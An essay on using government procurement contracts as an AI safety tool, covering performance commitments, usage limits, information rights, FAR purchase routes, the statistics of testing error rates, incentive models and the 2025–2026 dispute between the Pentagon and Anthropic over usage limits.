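# Procurement contracts as a safety instrument: what vendor terms can and cannot do when the buyer cannot test

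## What a safety term in a contract promises and what it takes to enforce one

Governments buy most of their artificial intelligence (AI) from private companies. A benefits office may order a chatbot, a school district may lease weapons scanners, and a defence ministry may pay for access to a large language model. In each case, a contract sets what the company delivers and what the buyer pays. Many of these contracts now also contain safety terms, which are provisions meant to prevent or limit harm from the purchased system. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) describes the practice in the United States as "regulation by contract", in which the rules for a military AI system increasingly come from an agreement between the government and one vendor and bind only those two parties.

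Such a promise helps only if someone can tell when a party breaks it. Many public buyers lack testing capacity, meaning the staff, data, computing and access needed to measure a system's behaviour themselves. Contract wording is easier to find. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for public buyers, lists model AI clauses from the European Union, the Australian government and the Society for Computers and Law, but warns that even the most stringent contract is "not a failsafe for managing risk".

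### Three kinds of safety term

A performance commitment is a vendor's binding promise about how the system will behave, such as a maximum error rate. The buyer's staff and the public encounter wrong answers one at a time, and the vendor may hold further evidence of a breach in logs, internal test results and complaints from other customers. None of this amounts to an error rate. A single wrong answer is consistent with a promise of 99% accuracy, so someone has to measure how often the system is wrong to establish a breach.

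A usage limit restricts what the government may do with the system, so the government is the party that can breach it. The vendor wants to know about a breach but often has trouble detecting one. Its engineers can watch the traffic and block some requests if the system runs on the vendor's own servers. On a classified network or inside another company's product, they may see nothing, and only the officials who chose the use would know about it. Some contracts replace usage limits with "any lawful use" language, which lets the government use the system for any legal purpose, even one the vendor's own policy prohibits.

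Information rights entitle the buyer to documents, logs, notices of change, or access for audit and testing. They bind the vendor, and a breach is usually a failure to disclose something. An agency that receives no notice of a model update cannot tell whether the vendor changed nothing or failed to report a change. It learns of an unreported change from a shift in the system's behaviour, a whistleblower or a journalist. Performance commitments still depend heavily on these rights, because a buyer without them has only self-attestation, the vendor's own statement that it meets the requirement.

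### One promise, followed to its end

Suppose a benefits agency buys a system that answers claimants' questions, and the vendor promises that at most 1% of answers will contain a harmful error. To enforce that promise, the agency needs a measurable requirement, access to the system, a test, a finding that survives a dispute, a remedy, and the will to use it. The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for US federal purchases, covers the same problem for ordinary goods. *FAR Overhaul*, Part 46, the rulebook's revised chapter on quality, calls the government's ability to enforce a warranty "essential to the effectiveness of any warranty". Officials deciding whether to ask for a warranty must consider how hard it will be to establish that a defect exists and to trace responsibility for it.

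The contract first has to define "harmful error" so that two strangers would apply the term the same way, and state what the 1% is a percentage of. If a typical conversation contains ten answers and errors fall at random, a system with a 1% error rate per answer goes wrong at least once in nearly 10% of conversations. The vendor and the agency can then read the same logs and honestly report error rates that differ almost tenfold. The contract also has to specify which questions count (those from all claimants, or only from those writing in English), the period covered, and who does the scoring. Without these details, the parties will argue at every later step about what the vendor promised.

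Next the agency needs access, meaning the right and the technical means to put its own questions to the version that claimants are using and to keep the answers. American commercial purchasing rules make this harder to get. *FAR Overhaul*, Part 12, which covers commercial products and services, generally bars agencies from requiring technical information about commercial software that the vendor does not customarily give the public. The FAR also has a clause requiring contractors to report nonconforming items, but Part 46 forbids contracting officers to include it in commercial purchases under Part 12. An agency therefore has to negotiate for access if it wants to see more than the vendor chooses to show.

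Somebody then has to assemble questions, establish the right answers and score the replies. This testing can happen before purchase, at acceptance or during use. For commercial services, Part 12 has agencies rely on the contractor for all the inspection and testing needed before it presents the service to the government. The government keeps its right to test the service after that, but an office with nobody to do the testing can make little use of that right. Part 46 allows an official to accept goods on a certificate of conformance, in which the vendor formally attests to its own compliance, instead of inspecting them at source. The official may do this only if a defect would cause small losses, or if the vendor's record suggests that the goods will probably be sound and that it will repair any defects without dispute. An agency that takes a vendor's word about a benefits system because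 it has no alternative is also accepting self-attestation in place of inspection, and it may meet neither condition.

The result also has to withstand a challenge from the vendor. When a vendor appeals, the board or court hears the facts afresh and the agency's own findings do not bind it, according to *Contract Disputes Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States. The vendor's expert will ask who picked the questions, which version produced the answers, and whether the scorers applied the same standard throughout. To prove an error rate above 1%, the agency needs more than a folder of screenshots, which can only show that errors occur.

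A remedy is what a party can obtain after a breach, such as correction, money, suspension or termination. If the contract attaches none to the 1% promise, the agency must rely on general clauses that were not written with error rates in mind. Its officials must also want to act, and they may not if they have already closed the call centre that the system replaced. Part 46 lets a contracting officer accept seriously nonconforming services for reasons such as economy or urgency. The officer must weigh technical advice that the services are safe to use and will do their job, and must obtain a price reduction or something else of value. This safeguard works only if the agency has a technical office able to give that advice. Otherwise, the vendor is the agency's best-informed adviser on whether to tolerate the breach.

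### How the purchase route shapes the terms

Federal agencies buy AI by several routes, and the route determines much of what a safety term can contain. Most routes are governed by the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). An executive order of April 2025 began an overhaul of the FAR, and agencies adopted the new text through class deviations, which are standing instructions to use it in place of the codified version. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 12* (2026) put the new Part 12, which covers commercial buying, into effect at the Pentagon on 1 February 2026. In June the FAR Council, which writes the regulation, was putting overhauled parts through formal rulemaking. The new Part 12 requires agencies to buy commercial products or services whenever they determine that available ones meet their needs.

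Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, compares the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* The table combines that comparison with her account of sales through integrators, which build another firm's AI model into their own products.

| Route | Where the safety terms come from | Where a dispute goes |
|---|---|---|
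| Commercial purchase (FAR Part 12) | The vendor's customary licence and a standard government clause | Contract Disputes Act |
| AI feature added to an existing software licence | The base agreement, which the agency would have to reopen | Usually the Contract Disputes Act |
| Order under a General Services Administration (GSA) schedule | A master agreement that GSA negotiated | Contract Disputes Act |
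| Negotiated purchase (FAR Part 15) | Tailored bargaining, at higher cost and over a longer time | Contract Disputes Act |
| Other transaction agreement | Whatever the parties negotiate | Whatever procedure the parties wrote in |
| Sale through an integrator | The integrator's government contract, plus a separate contract between integrator and developer | Each contract separately |

On the commercial route, which Tillipman describes as the most common for AI, a safety term can be overridden because the drafter put it in the wrong document. The standard clause, *Contract Terms and Conditions—Commercial Products and Commercial Services* (2023), ranks the parts of the contract in case they conflict. The schedule of supplies and services ranks first. Addenda, including any software licence, rank fourth, above the clause's own paragraphs on inspection and warranty. The specification ranks ninth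 and last. If the 1% promise is in the specification and the vendor's licence disclaims all promises about accuracy, the licence takes precedence. According to a Department of Homeland Security memorandum, the overhaul keeps this clause with plain-language and other edits.

Other transaction agreements, which only certain agencies may use and which often pay for prototypes, lie outside the FAR. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Issues Updated Other Transactions (OT) Guide* (2023) puts defence spending through them at more than $37 billion from 2019 through 2021. An agency with strong engineers could use the freedom from the FAR to require a testing programme that commercial rules discourage, but one without them has no default inspection, warranty or dispute clause to fall back on.

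When an agency buys a model through an integrator, it has no contract with the model's developer. Part 46 requires officials dealing with a subcontractor over quality to word what they say so that it doesn't create one. If the model misbehaves, the agency's claim is against the integrator, which may know little more about the model than the agency does. If an official uses the model for something the developer forbids, the developer's complaint is also against the integrator. Tillipman points out that the developer's own agreement with the government may then not fully determine how the model is used in the field.

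### Remedies, and why they come late

For a commercial purchase, the 2023 clause sets the default remedies. The government may require the vendor to repair, replace or redo nonconforming work at no extra charge, and may seek a price reduction if that fails. The vendor also warrants that what it delivers is fit for the particular purpose described in the contract, so a precise statement of purpose gives the buyer some protection even without a numerical requirement.

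Once the government has accepted an item, it must act on a defect within a reasonable time of when it discovered the defect or should have, and before the item's condition changes substantially for a reason other than the defect. Both limits are awkward for a buyer that cannot test. The reasonable time may start running when a more competent buyer would have noticed the defect. The vendor can also replace a hosted model overnight, which leaves the government with proof about a version that no longer exists.

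The clause also excludes consequential damages, the knock-on losses from a defect, for items the government has accepted, unless an express warranty provides otherwise. For the benefits agency, these are the large costs of reopening thousands of cases, answering lawsuits and hiring temporary staff. A price reduction on the software covers none of them, and the claimants who received the wrong answers are not parties to the contract.

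The government can also end the contract. It can terminate for cause when a vendor defaults, fails to comply with any term, or fails on request to give adequate assurances of future performance, and it then owes nothing for work it has not accepted. It can terminate for convenience without a breach, but it must then pay the vendor a share of the price for work done plus reasonable charges resulting from the termination. If an agency terminates for cause and cannot justify it afterwards, the law treats the termination as one for convenience. An agency that suspects a breach but cannot prove it can therefore still end the contract, but it has to pay the vendor, and there is no finding against the vendor. For such an agency, the power to demand assurances may be more useful because it requires the vendor to produce the evidence, although someone must still judge whether that evidence is adequate.

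Disputes under FAR contracts follow the Contract Disputes Act of 1978. Claims by either side begin with a final decision from the contracting officer (Justice Department, *Contract Disputes Act*). The officer who rules on the claim also represents the agency in the contract. The decision is due within 60 days for claims up to $100,000 and within a reasonable time for larger ones. A vendor that disagrees has 90 days to appeal to a board of contract appeals or 12 months to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. If it does neither, the decision becomes final. Appeals on Pentagon and NASA contracts go to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, while those on most civilian contracts go to a civilian board (Inside Government Contracts, *The Forum You Chose Yesterday May Control the Claim You File Tomorrow*, 2026).

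The armed services board received 371 cases in fiscal year 2025 and closed 399, according to the law firm Bradley (2025). It decided 140 of the closed cases on the merits, and contractors won at least part of their case in about 67% of those decisions. The same figures on LexBlog show 748 appeals pending at the end of the year, nearly two years' work at that pace. These numbers cover all kinds of defence contracts and only the disputes that nobody settled, so they predict little about an AI case. They do suggest that an agency should not expect a tribunal to take its word for a breach, or to rule quickly.

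Usage limits are harder to enforce under this system. During a dispute the vendor usually has to keep performing and seek relief afterwards, and Tillipman notes that the relief is usually money. But a vendor whose system an agency used for forbidden surveillance may have lost no revenue, and paying the vendor does nothing for the people under surveillance. A vendor with termination rights can withdraw its product, but only after the use has happened, and the government can respond forcefully. In a 2026 dispute over usage limits, for example, the Pentagon designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. A technical control, such as a filter that blocks the request, can prevent the use in the first place. Whether such a control exists and stays in place depends on who runs the servers and whether the contract lets the government demand its removal.

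Other transaction agreements fall outside the Contract Disputes Act, so a party may first have to argue over whether any court can hear its complaint. McDowell, in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, calls this a "jurisdictional black hole". The contractor Spectre Corporation sought $47 million from the government under a NASA-style agreement of this type and a related licence. In June 2017 the Court of Federal Claims ruled for the first time that damages were available for breach of such an agreement (Morrison Foerster, *Court of Federal Claims Asserts Jurisdiction Over OTA Claim*, 2017). The same court rejected Spectre's claim more than eight years later, in August 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *Other Transactions vs Procurement Contracts*, 2025).

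### How many answers the agency has to score

Even if the benefits agency finds staff for a test, the best result it can hope for is a run with no harmful errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no harmful errors in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 answers, that chance is about 4.9%. A system with a rate above 1% would produce such a run less than one time in twenty, so a clean run of 300 supports a promise of at most 1% at 95% confidence. Statisticians use the 3/n rule to estimate this limit. Zero failures in n trials puts the upper limit on the error rate at roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. By the same rule, a promise of at most one harmful error in 10,000 answers needs about 30,000 clean trials.

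At ten minutes an answer, a caseworker can score 300 answers in 50 hours, which a small agency can manage. Scoring 30,000 takes 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. For dangerous systems, only strict promises are worth having, and few buyers can score enough answers to check them.

A clean run is also a hard standard to meet, even for a vendor that keeps its promise. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the permitted maximum, would show at least one harmful error in 300 answers about 78% of the time. One error in 300 fails to confirm the promise, but it is also far from the proof of breach that a dispute requires.

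Suppose the true rate is 2%, double what the vendor promised. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting this (the test's power) and accepts at most a 5% risk of accusing a vendor whose rate is exactly 1%. With p₀ as the promised rate and p₁ as the true one, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which comes to about 800 scored answers. Among 800, a vendor at the promised rate makes about 8 harmful errors and a vendor at 2% makes about 16. Chance scatters both counts, and the line between them falls at 13 or 14. One breach in five of this size still escapes. Smaller breaches are far harder to prove: telling a true 1.2% from the promised 1% takes about 16,000 answers.

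These figures hold only if the test questions are independent draws from the questions the system will meet in use. A system might err on 0.5% of routine questions and on 10% of harder ones, such as those about overlapping disability and housing claims. If the hard questions make up 2% of the test, the measured error rate is about 0.7% and the vendor passes. If they make up 20% of real traffic, the error rate for claimants is 2.4%. Repetition also makes a test less informative, since 300 answers to rephrasings of 30 questions carry much less information than answers to 300 separate questions. Scoring errors can distort the result as well. If reviewers wrongly mark 1% of good answers as harmful, a vendor with a true rate of exactly 1% appears to be at about 2%.

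A vendor that knows the questions in advance can train on them or add special handling for them, and a clean run then shows only that it prepared well. An independent test, which someone other than the vendor designs and runs on data the vendor has not seen, prevents this, but a vendor with unlimited retries can still pass by luck. Even with fresh questions every time, a vendor whose system fails on exactly 1% of questions has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run of 300 in ten attempts.

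When the vendor updates the model, the agency can only guess how far the 300 clean answers from the old version apply to the new one. With monthly updates, it needs 3,600 scored answers a year to keep testing the 1% promise, and 360,000 for a promise of one in 10,000. With an information right to notice of changes, the agency at least knows when to start testing again. Without that notice, it may go on relying on evidence about a system it no longer has.

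### What a vendor stands to lose

Testing matters to a vendor because it changes the chance that a breach will be detected. In the simplest model of deterrence, a vendor complies when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as what the vendor saves by not complying. If keeping the 1% promise would cost $2 million in extra evaluation and engineering, a $4 million penalty is enough when the chance of detection is 50%, but the penalty has to be $40 million when the chance is 5%.

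The chance of detection in this calculation has to cover every step from the first suspicion to the remedy. If an agency has a 50% chance of noticing the breach, a 50% chance of proving it, and a 20% chance of acting on the proof, the combined chance is 5%.

The default remedies look weak against these figures. If the vendor only has to do the work properly after a breach, it pays roughly the $2 million it originally saved, so the penalty deters only when detection is certain. A refund cannot exceed the price, so on a $10 million contract, even a full refund deters this vendor only if the chance of detection is at least 20%.

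Other losses can add to the penalty. Contracting officers can record poor performance, and *FAR Overhaul*, Part 12 treats past performance as an important factor in later awards. For a vendor that depends on government work, that record may matter more than any refund. Under the False Claims Act, a federal fraud statute, a vendor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe triple the government's damages. Both still require somebody to establish the breach. The model also assumes that the vendor calculates whether to keep its promise. A company that has never measured its own rate of harmful errors cannot make the comparison, and it may break the promise in good faith.

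In theory, a buyer with poor detection can compensate by writing a larger penalty into the contract. The vendor will probably charge for this. *FAR Overhaul*, Part 46 includes the contractor's charge for accepting the liability in the costs of a warranty. Some vendors would refuse a $40 million exposure at any price. The 800-answer test has an 80% chance of catching a true rate of 2%, so a buyer that can run it and reliably acts on the result needs a penalty of only $2.5 million. Scoring the answers takes about 130 hours at ten minutes each.

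## Can a contract stand in for the buyer's own technical knowledge?

Few public buyers could run the 800-answer test. People who favour procurement as a safety tool argue that many buyers do not need to. They say the buyer should write down what it wants, hold the vendor responsible for the result, and pay someone else to check.

### The case for relying on the contract

A vendor usually knows far more about its system than any customer does, including where it fails and what a fix would cost. If the contract makes the vendor pay for harm, the vendor has a reason to use that knowledge, and the buyer doesn't have to acquire it. With an indemnity, a promise to cover certain losses, the buyer may not even have to prove an error rate. The benefits agency from the earlier example would only have to show that a wrong answer cost a claimant money, and the vendor would owe the same for that answer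 whether the system's error rate was 0.5% or 5%.

An indemnity works for harms that people notice. A claimant who loses a month's rent may complain, but one who reads that she is ineligible and never applies probably won't, so the vendor pays nothing. The vendor's assets also limit what it can pay. A start-up with $3 million in the bank has little reason to fear a $100 million liability more than a $10 million one.

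Outside testers can fill some of this gap. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue that states cannot simply accept a supplier's assurances about reliability. They would have states verify those assurances with their own experts or through third-party evaluators they trust. Britain's Ministry of Defence launched a pilot of a shared facility in November 2025. Its AI Model Arena, developed with the company Advai, evaluates models against the ministry's benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Outside testing is a good option for small buyers. With a shared facility, an office that buys one model every three years doesn't need a laboratory, but it still needs somebody with enough technical knowledge to tell the testers which uses matter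 and understand what they report. If the vendor chooses and pays the testers, it has an obvious interest in choosing lenient ones.

Contracts are also quicker to write than laws, as Anke Allenhöfer, a lawyer at a defence technology company, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). She presents procurement as an interim measure until binding rules arrive, and as a lasting source of detail that general regulation cannot supply. But the parties can remove terms just as quickly, and many buyers never add them. Kim and Kesari analysed thousands of AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* (2026), and report that state and local AI contracts overwhelmingly lack provisions on transparency, fairness and accountability.

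Allenhöfer's main argument is that a tender can influence a system's design before developers settle it. They choose the architecture, training data, testing methods and controls for human oversight early on, and changing these later is difficult and expensive. She would exclude any product that fails verifiable criteria drawn from the law of armed conflict, then award points for qualities such as robustness and traceability. The contract would also oblige the vendor to accept repeated legal reviews as the system changes. If several large buyers set similar requirements, vendors would have a commercial reason to meet them in every product they sell. The Pentagon, the US government's biggest technology buyer, is large enough to do some of this alone. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) describes how the Pentagon's requirements can become de facto rules beyond military systems.

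This leverage depends on who does the scoring. Officials who cannot measure robustness will end up scoring the vendor's description of it, which the vendor can improve more cheaply than the system itself. Goussac and Boulanin see the same opportunity to shape design, but warn that close collaboration can let industry shape the military's requirements instead. They also describe existing methods for testing machine-learning systems as expensive and far from comprehensive. They recommend that states publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing protocols, but someone in government has to know enough to choose those rates.

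Buyers use many products they could never test. A hospital buys drugs without running clinical trials, and a town hall installs a lift without calculating the load on its cables. In both cases, somebody other than the seller has usually checked the product, and it behaves much the same way for every customer. Some AI products come close to this. Thousands of offices may use the same transcription tool, and each user can see many of its mistakes. A chatbot for disability claims is different, because the agency can learn little from its success with a retailer's customers, and a claimant often cannot recognise a wrong answer.

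### Regulation by contract and hidden policy choices

Tillipman's objections to "regulation by contract" go beyond the difficulty of testing. She argues that an agreement between an agency and a vendor involves no public deliberation and is less durable than a statute. She also argues that enforcement in practice depends more on the vendor's technical controls than on the contract's wording, and that the government has an unusual power to direct changes to the contract.

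Her examples are domestic surveillance, lethal targeting and intelligence oversight, where the government itself needs restraining. The objection is weaker against a vendor's promise of accurate benefits advice, because the agency and the public both want that accuracy and no legislature will set an error rate for every chatbot.

In *Buying Blind* (2026), Tillipman extends her criticism to federal buying in general, arguing that agencies are acquiring AI without adequate transparency, audit rights or testing requirements, and that these gaps will become operational risks as they deploy it. According to GW TAI (2026), a George Washington University site on trustworthy AI, she first studied AI as a way to reduce procurement risk, but cases of AI exploitation and changes in US rules shifted her focus. Her comment *Governance as a “Blocker”* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy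 makes "model objectivity" a primary standard for purchases without defining the term or telling contracting officers how to judge compliance. It also notes that retirements, buyouts and job cuts are shrinking the workforce that would have to make that judgement.

FAR Part 12 makes it difficult to improve contracts by adding audit rights and definitions, because it limits requests for technical information. Goodwin and Salem, writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation in 2026, attribute the difficulty of obtaining training data or audit logs to the theory behind Part 12, which treats the government as just another customer. They conclude that an agency using AI to write regulations generally cannot buy the underlying model through Part 12 and also follow the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs federal rulemaking.

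Mulligan and Bamberger argue in *Procurement as Policy* (2019) that designing a machine-learning system involves decisions about goals, values and acceptable risk. Even if the vendor keeps every promise, an agency that treats the system as an ordinary purchase leaves those decisions to the developer, without public deliberation.

A contract might promise 95% accuracy from a fraud detector that screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. On one setting, the detector catches 900 of the frauds and wrongly flags 4,000 honest claimants, so it classifies 95.9% of claims correctly. On a stricter setting, it catches 600 frauds and wrongly flags 500 honest claimants, for an accuracy of 99.1%. Both settings meet the contract, but the first puts 3,500 more honest people under suspicion in order to catch 300 more frauds. An official who chose between them openly would have to defend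 the decision, but if the agency never learns that the setting exists, an engineer at the vendor makes the choice for it.

The agency could specify the setting in the contract. David Rubenstein, a law professor writing for the Yale Journal on Regulation, concedes that a "procurement mindset" can worsen the risks of government algorithms, but he argues that federal procurement law, once adapted, is well suited to reducing them. Sanchez-Graells is more pessimistic in *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence*, calling the British approach a "regulatory hallucination", after the plausible but incorrect answers that AI systems produce. Reviewing that article in *Can The Buyer Beware?*, Lynskey (2024) warns that procurement law may entrench private power at the expense of public power. Rubenstein's view is more plausible for an agency with at least one person who would think to ask about the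 fraud detector's setting.

### Quality that the contract cannot specify

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models what happens when a contract leaves out part of what the buyer wants. The paper uses the model to examine when a government should hire a contractor and when it should use its own employees, with prisons as the main example. A contractor can work on improving the service or on cutting its cost, and cheaper methods, such as hiring less qualified guards, tend to reduce quality. The contract is too incomplete to rule these methods out, so the contractor can use them without breaching it. Both sides can see the loss of quality, but neither could prove it to a court.

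An AI vendor can similarly cut costs by switching to a smaller model, employing fewer human reviewers, or skipping tests in less common languages. Let e be the effort it puts into cutting costs, measured in money. This effort saves c(e) and reduces the value of the service by b(e). The vendor keeps the savings and ignores the harm, so it maximises c(e) − e and stops where c′(e) = 1. Society would be best off if it stopped where c′(e) − b′(e) = 1.

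Suppose the savings are 4√e and the harm is 2√e, both in millions of dollars. The vendor's condition is 2/√e = 1, which gives e = 4. The social condition is 1/√e = 1, which gives e = 1. (Hart and colleagues assume that harm rises at least in proportion to effort. The square root keeps the arithmetic simple and does not change the direction of the result.)

| Who chooses the effort | Effort (e) | Savings | Harm to quality | Savings minus effort | Net gain to society |
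|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government employee | 0.25 | 2 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Social optimum | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Contractor that pays for half the harm | 2.25 | 6 | 3 | 3.75 | 0.75 |
| Contractor that pays for none of it | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

By going from e = 1 to e = 4, the contractor gains $1 million but costs the government another $2 million in lost quality, which eliminates the entire net benefit of the cost cutting. A government employee, by contrast, cuts costs too little, because the employee needs approval for any change and receives only half of its net value, but society still keeps $0.75 million. That figure assumes the agency could not carry out the employee's ideas without the employee. If it could, the employee's incentive would be even weaker.

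We can extend the example slightly to show the value of proving the harm in court. If the buyer can make the contractor pay for a share q of the harm, the contractor chooses e = (2 − q)² and society's net gain is 2q − q². Proving half the harm recovers three quarters of the lost value, and proving a tenth recovers 19%. In this example the first bit of testing capacity adds the most value, which is encouraging for agencies that could never afford a full evaluation programme.

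An agency that cannot test is worse off than the government in the model, which can at least see what it is getting. This affects improvements as well as cuts. In the model, a contractor that finds a way to improve quality negotiates a higher price and keeps half of the improvement's value. A benefits agency that cannot tell whether a new version makes fewer harmful errors has no reason to pay more for it. A vendor that expects this has little commercial reason to develop the safer version.

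In Hart and colleagues' model, a private contractor does better than a public employee when cost cutting barely harms quality, because the contractor has stronger incentives to save money and to innovate. Competition also helps if customers can judge quality and switch suppliers, since a contractor that cuts quality then loses revenue. An agency can change vendors too, but it first has to notice that the current one is doing badly. Hart and colleagues add that lazy or unmotivated politicians may write contracts that fail to protect the public and then fail to supervise them, which is a reason to keep a service in-house. Patronage is a reason to contract out, since politicians can use public jobs to reward their supporters.

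Few agencies could train a large language model, so building one in-house is often unrealistic. To avoid a badly specified purchase, an agency's practical options are to become a better-informed buyer, use the system more narrowly, or not buy it.

### When effort follows the measure

One response to the prison problem is to quantify more aspects of quality and write the measures into the contract. Holmström and Milgrom examined the risk of this in a 1991 paper on workers with several tasks. As Hart and colleagues summarise the result, strong incentives to pursue one objective can lead a person to shirk on others. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, and who therefore spends less time on everything the test omits.

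Suppose a vendor has 100 engineer-days to divide between fixing errors that the contract's test measures and fixing problems that the test misses, such as confusing answers to distressed claimants. Suppose also that the value to the public is √x + √y, where x is the number of days spent on the measured errors and y is the number spent on the other problems. An even split produces a value of about 14.1. If the contract rewards only the test result, the vendor spends all 100 days on the measured errors, and the value falls to 10, a loss of 29%. The agency's reports still show a success, because the measured error rate is as low as the vendor could make it.

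Holmström and Milgrom concluded that weak incentives can be better than strong ones when an important part of the job goes unmeasured. A bigger penalty may therefore not make up for a buyer's poor detection. A $40 million penalty tied to a narrow test gives the vendor a strong reason to focus on that test and neglect everything else. The problem is smaller when the same work improves both measured and unmeasured quality. Correcting an outdated rule in the chatbot's source material, for example, helps with test questions and with questions that nobody thought to test. When the two compete for the vendor's effort, the buyer needs a broader test with questions the vendor cannot predict, and designing one takes the technical knowledge that the contract was meant to replace.

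### Measured effects of buyer competence

In *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (2019), Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues studied whether more competent public offices get better results from their contractors. They examined 122,533 completed US federal contracts for services and works from 2010 to 2015, awarded by 96 bureaus. They measured competence using an annual survey in which federal employees rate the overall quality of their unit's work.

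NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest competence ratings, yet their contracts ran over time and budget more than those of the Departments of Veterans Affairs and Justice, which had the lowest. This is probably because the most competent agencies buy the most difficult things, so simply comparing agencies would have been misleading. The researchers instead looked at bureaus where relatively young, well-paid managers and other white-collar staff had died. Such deaths reduce a bureau's competence but should be unrelated to how complex its contracts are.

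With this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in competence reduced delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half. Decarolis and colleagues estimate that if every bureau matched one of NASA's research centres, which ranks in the top tenth, cost overruns would fall by about $2.6 billion a year across the contracts they studied. Their evidence suggests that much of the effect comes from cooperation within the office. An agency that hires one AI specialist and seats that person far from the contracting officers may therefore gain less than it hopes.

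Studies of simpler purchases also find large differences between buyers. Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009), cited by Decarolis and colleagues, estimated that Italian public bodies would save 21% of their spending if they all paid the prices that the best tenth of buyers paid. They attributed 83% of the waste to inefficiency and 17% to corruption. Best, Hjort and Szakonyi compared the prices that Russian public buyers paid for the same goods. In their 2017 draft, they attributed 60% of the price variation from 2011 to 2015 to the officials and organisations in charge of the purchases. In the 2023 published version, which covers 16 million purchases, they lowered that share to 39%.

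These results suggest that good standard terms cannot make up for a weak buyer. The American bureaus got very different results under largely the same federal rules. The researchers could not observe the penalties in individual contracts, so some of the difference may come from competent offices writing better terms. Even then, the better terms would depend on the buyer's competence, which makes them a poor substitute for it.

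The studies provide much less evidence about AI safety, because none measured whether a product harmed anyone. In the American data, a contract that finishes on time and on budget gets a perfect score, even if the office accepted a faulty system without noticing. An office that delays acceptance to repeat a failed test gets a worse score. The competence measure covers management and teamwork as well as skill, so the 23% and 29% figures don't show how much an agency would gain by hiring people who can evaluate a model. The Russian and Italian studies are even less relevant because they cover the prices of standard goods, which a buyer can inspect much more easily than an AI model.

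### How AI companies see the Pentagon as a buyer

More direct evidence on AI purchases comes from the sellers. For his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) invited 370 American AI companies to take a survey, and 111 completed it. He then interviewed 15 of the participants. Many interviewees believed that the Pentagon awarded some contracts to the companies with the best marketing instead of the best technology because it lacked technical knowledge. One Silicon Valley executive said that officials who cannot evaluate the options will struggle to recognise a new and better one.

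Sellers have a reason to favour this explanation, since a company that loses a contract would rather blame the winner's marketing than its own product. Bowne treats the answers as perceptions, not facts, and cautions against generalising from a sample that was not random. He finished the thesis in February 2023, before the Pentagon's large agreements with language-model companies. But the complaint fits what the theory predicts for a buyer that cannot observe quality, and the interviews contain more specific accounts of how buyers' weak technical knowledge affects contract terms.

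Most interviewees said contracting officers typically did not understand why they needed particular rights to software and data, and therefore asked for more than was reasonable. Several companies said they would refuse a contract that gave the government unlimited rights. But according to Bowne, companies generally accepted that the Pentagon might need, for example, access to training data to check for bias, provided it paid fairly and kept the data from third parties. An official who can explain the purpose of an information right may therefore obtain one that a standard clause would not secure.

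Interviewees also doubted that a buyer could write a detailed specification for a machine-learning system before anyone had built and tried a version of it. They preferred pilots and demonstrations to written proposals. One described a competition in which the agency supplied a synthetic dataset and had the companies run their products on it. The interviewee's firm, a newcomer to defence work, beat a major contractor and believed it would have lost on a written proposal. This is one account from a winner, and the test came before the contract, so it could not show what the product did afterwards. The test let the agency compare working systems on data it chose, but the agency needed someone who could build the dataset.

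## The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, 2025 to 2026

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed prototype agreements worth up to $200 million each with four developers of large language models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. By March 2026 it had moved to exclude Anthropic, which would not give up two usage limits. The Pentagon is a far stronger buyer than a benefits agency and has staff who can test a model, but the vendor needs to detect any breach of the usage limits.

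### From prototype to exclusion

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Judge Rita Lin sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for the military, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

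In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy in an AI strategy memo, which ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language within 180 days. As Tillipman points out, the memo also told the department to use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. That instruction can cover refusals built into the software as well as contract wording.

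Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft terms with Under Secretary Emil Michael from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet conduct lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. Hegseth met him on 24 February, called the concerns "understandable", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

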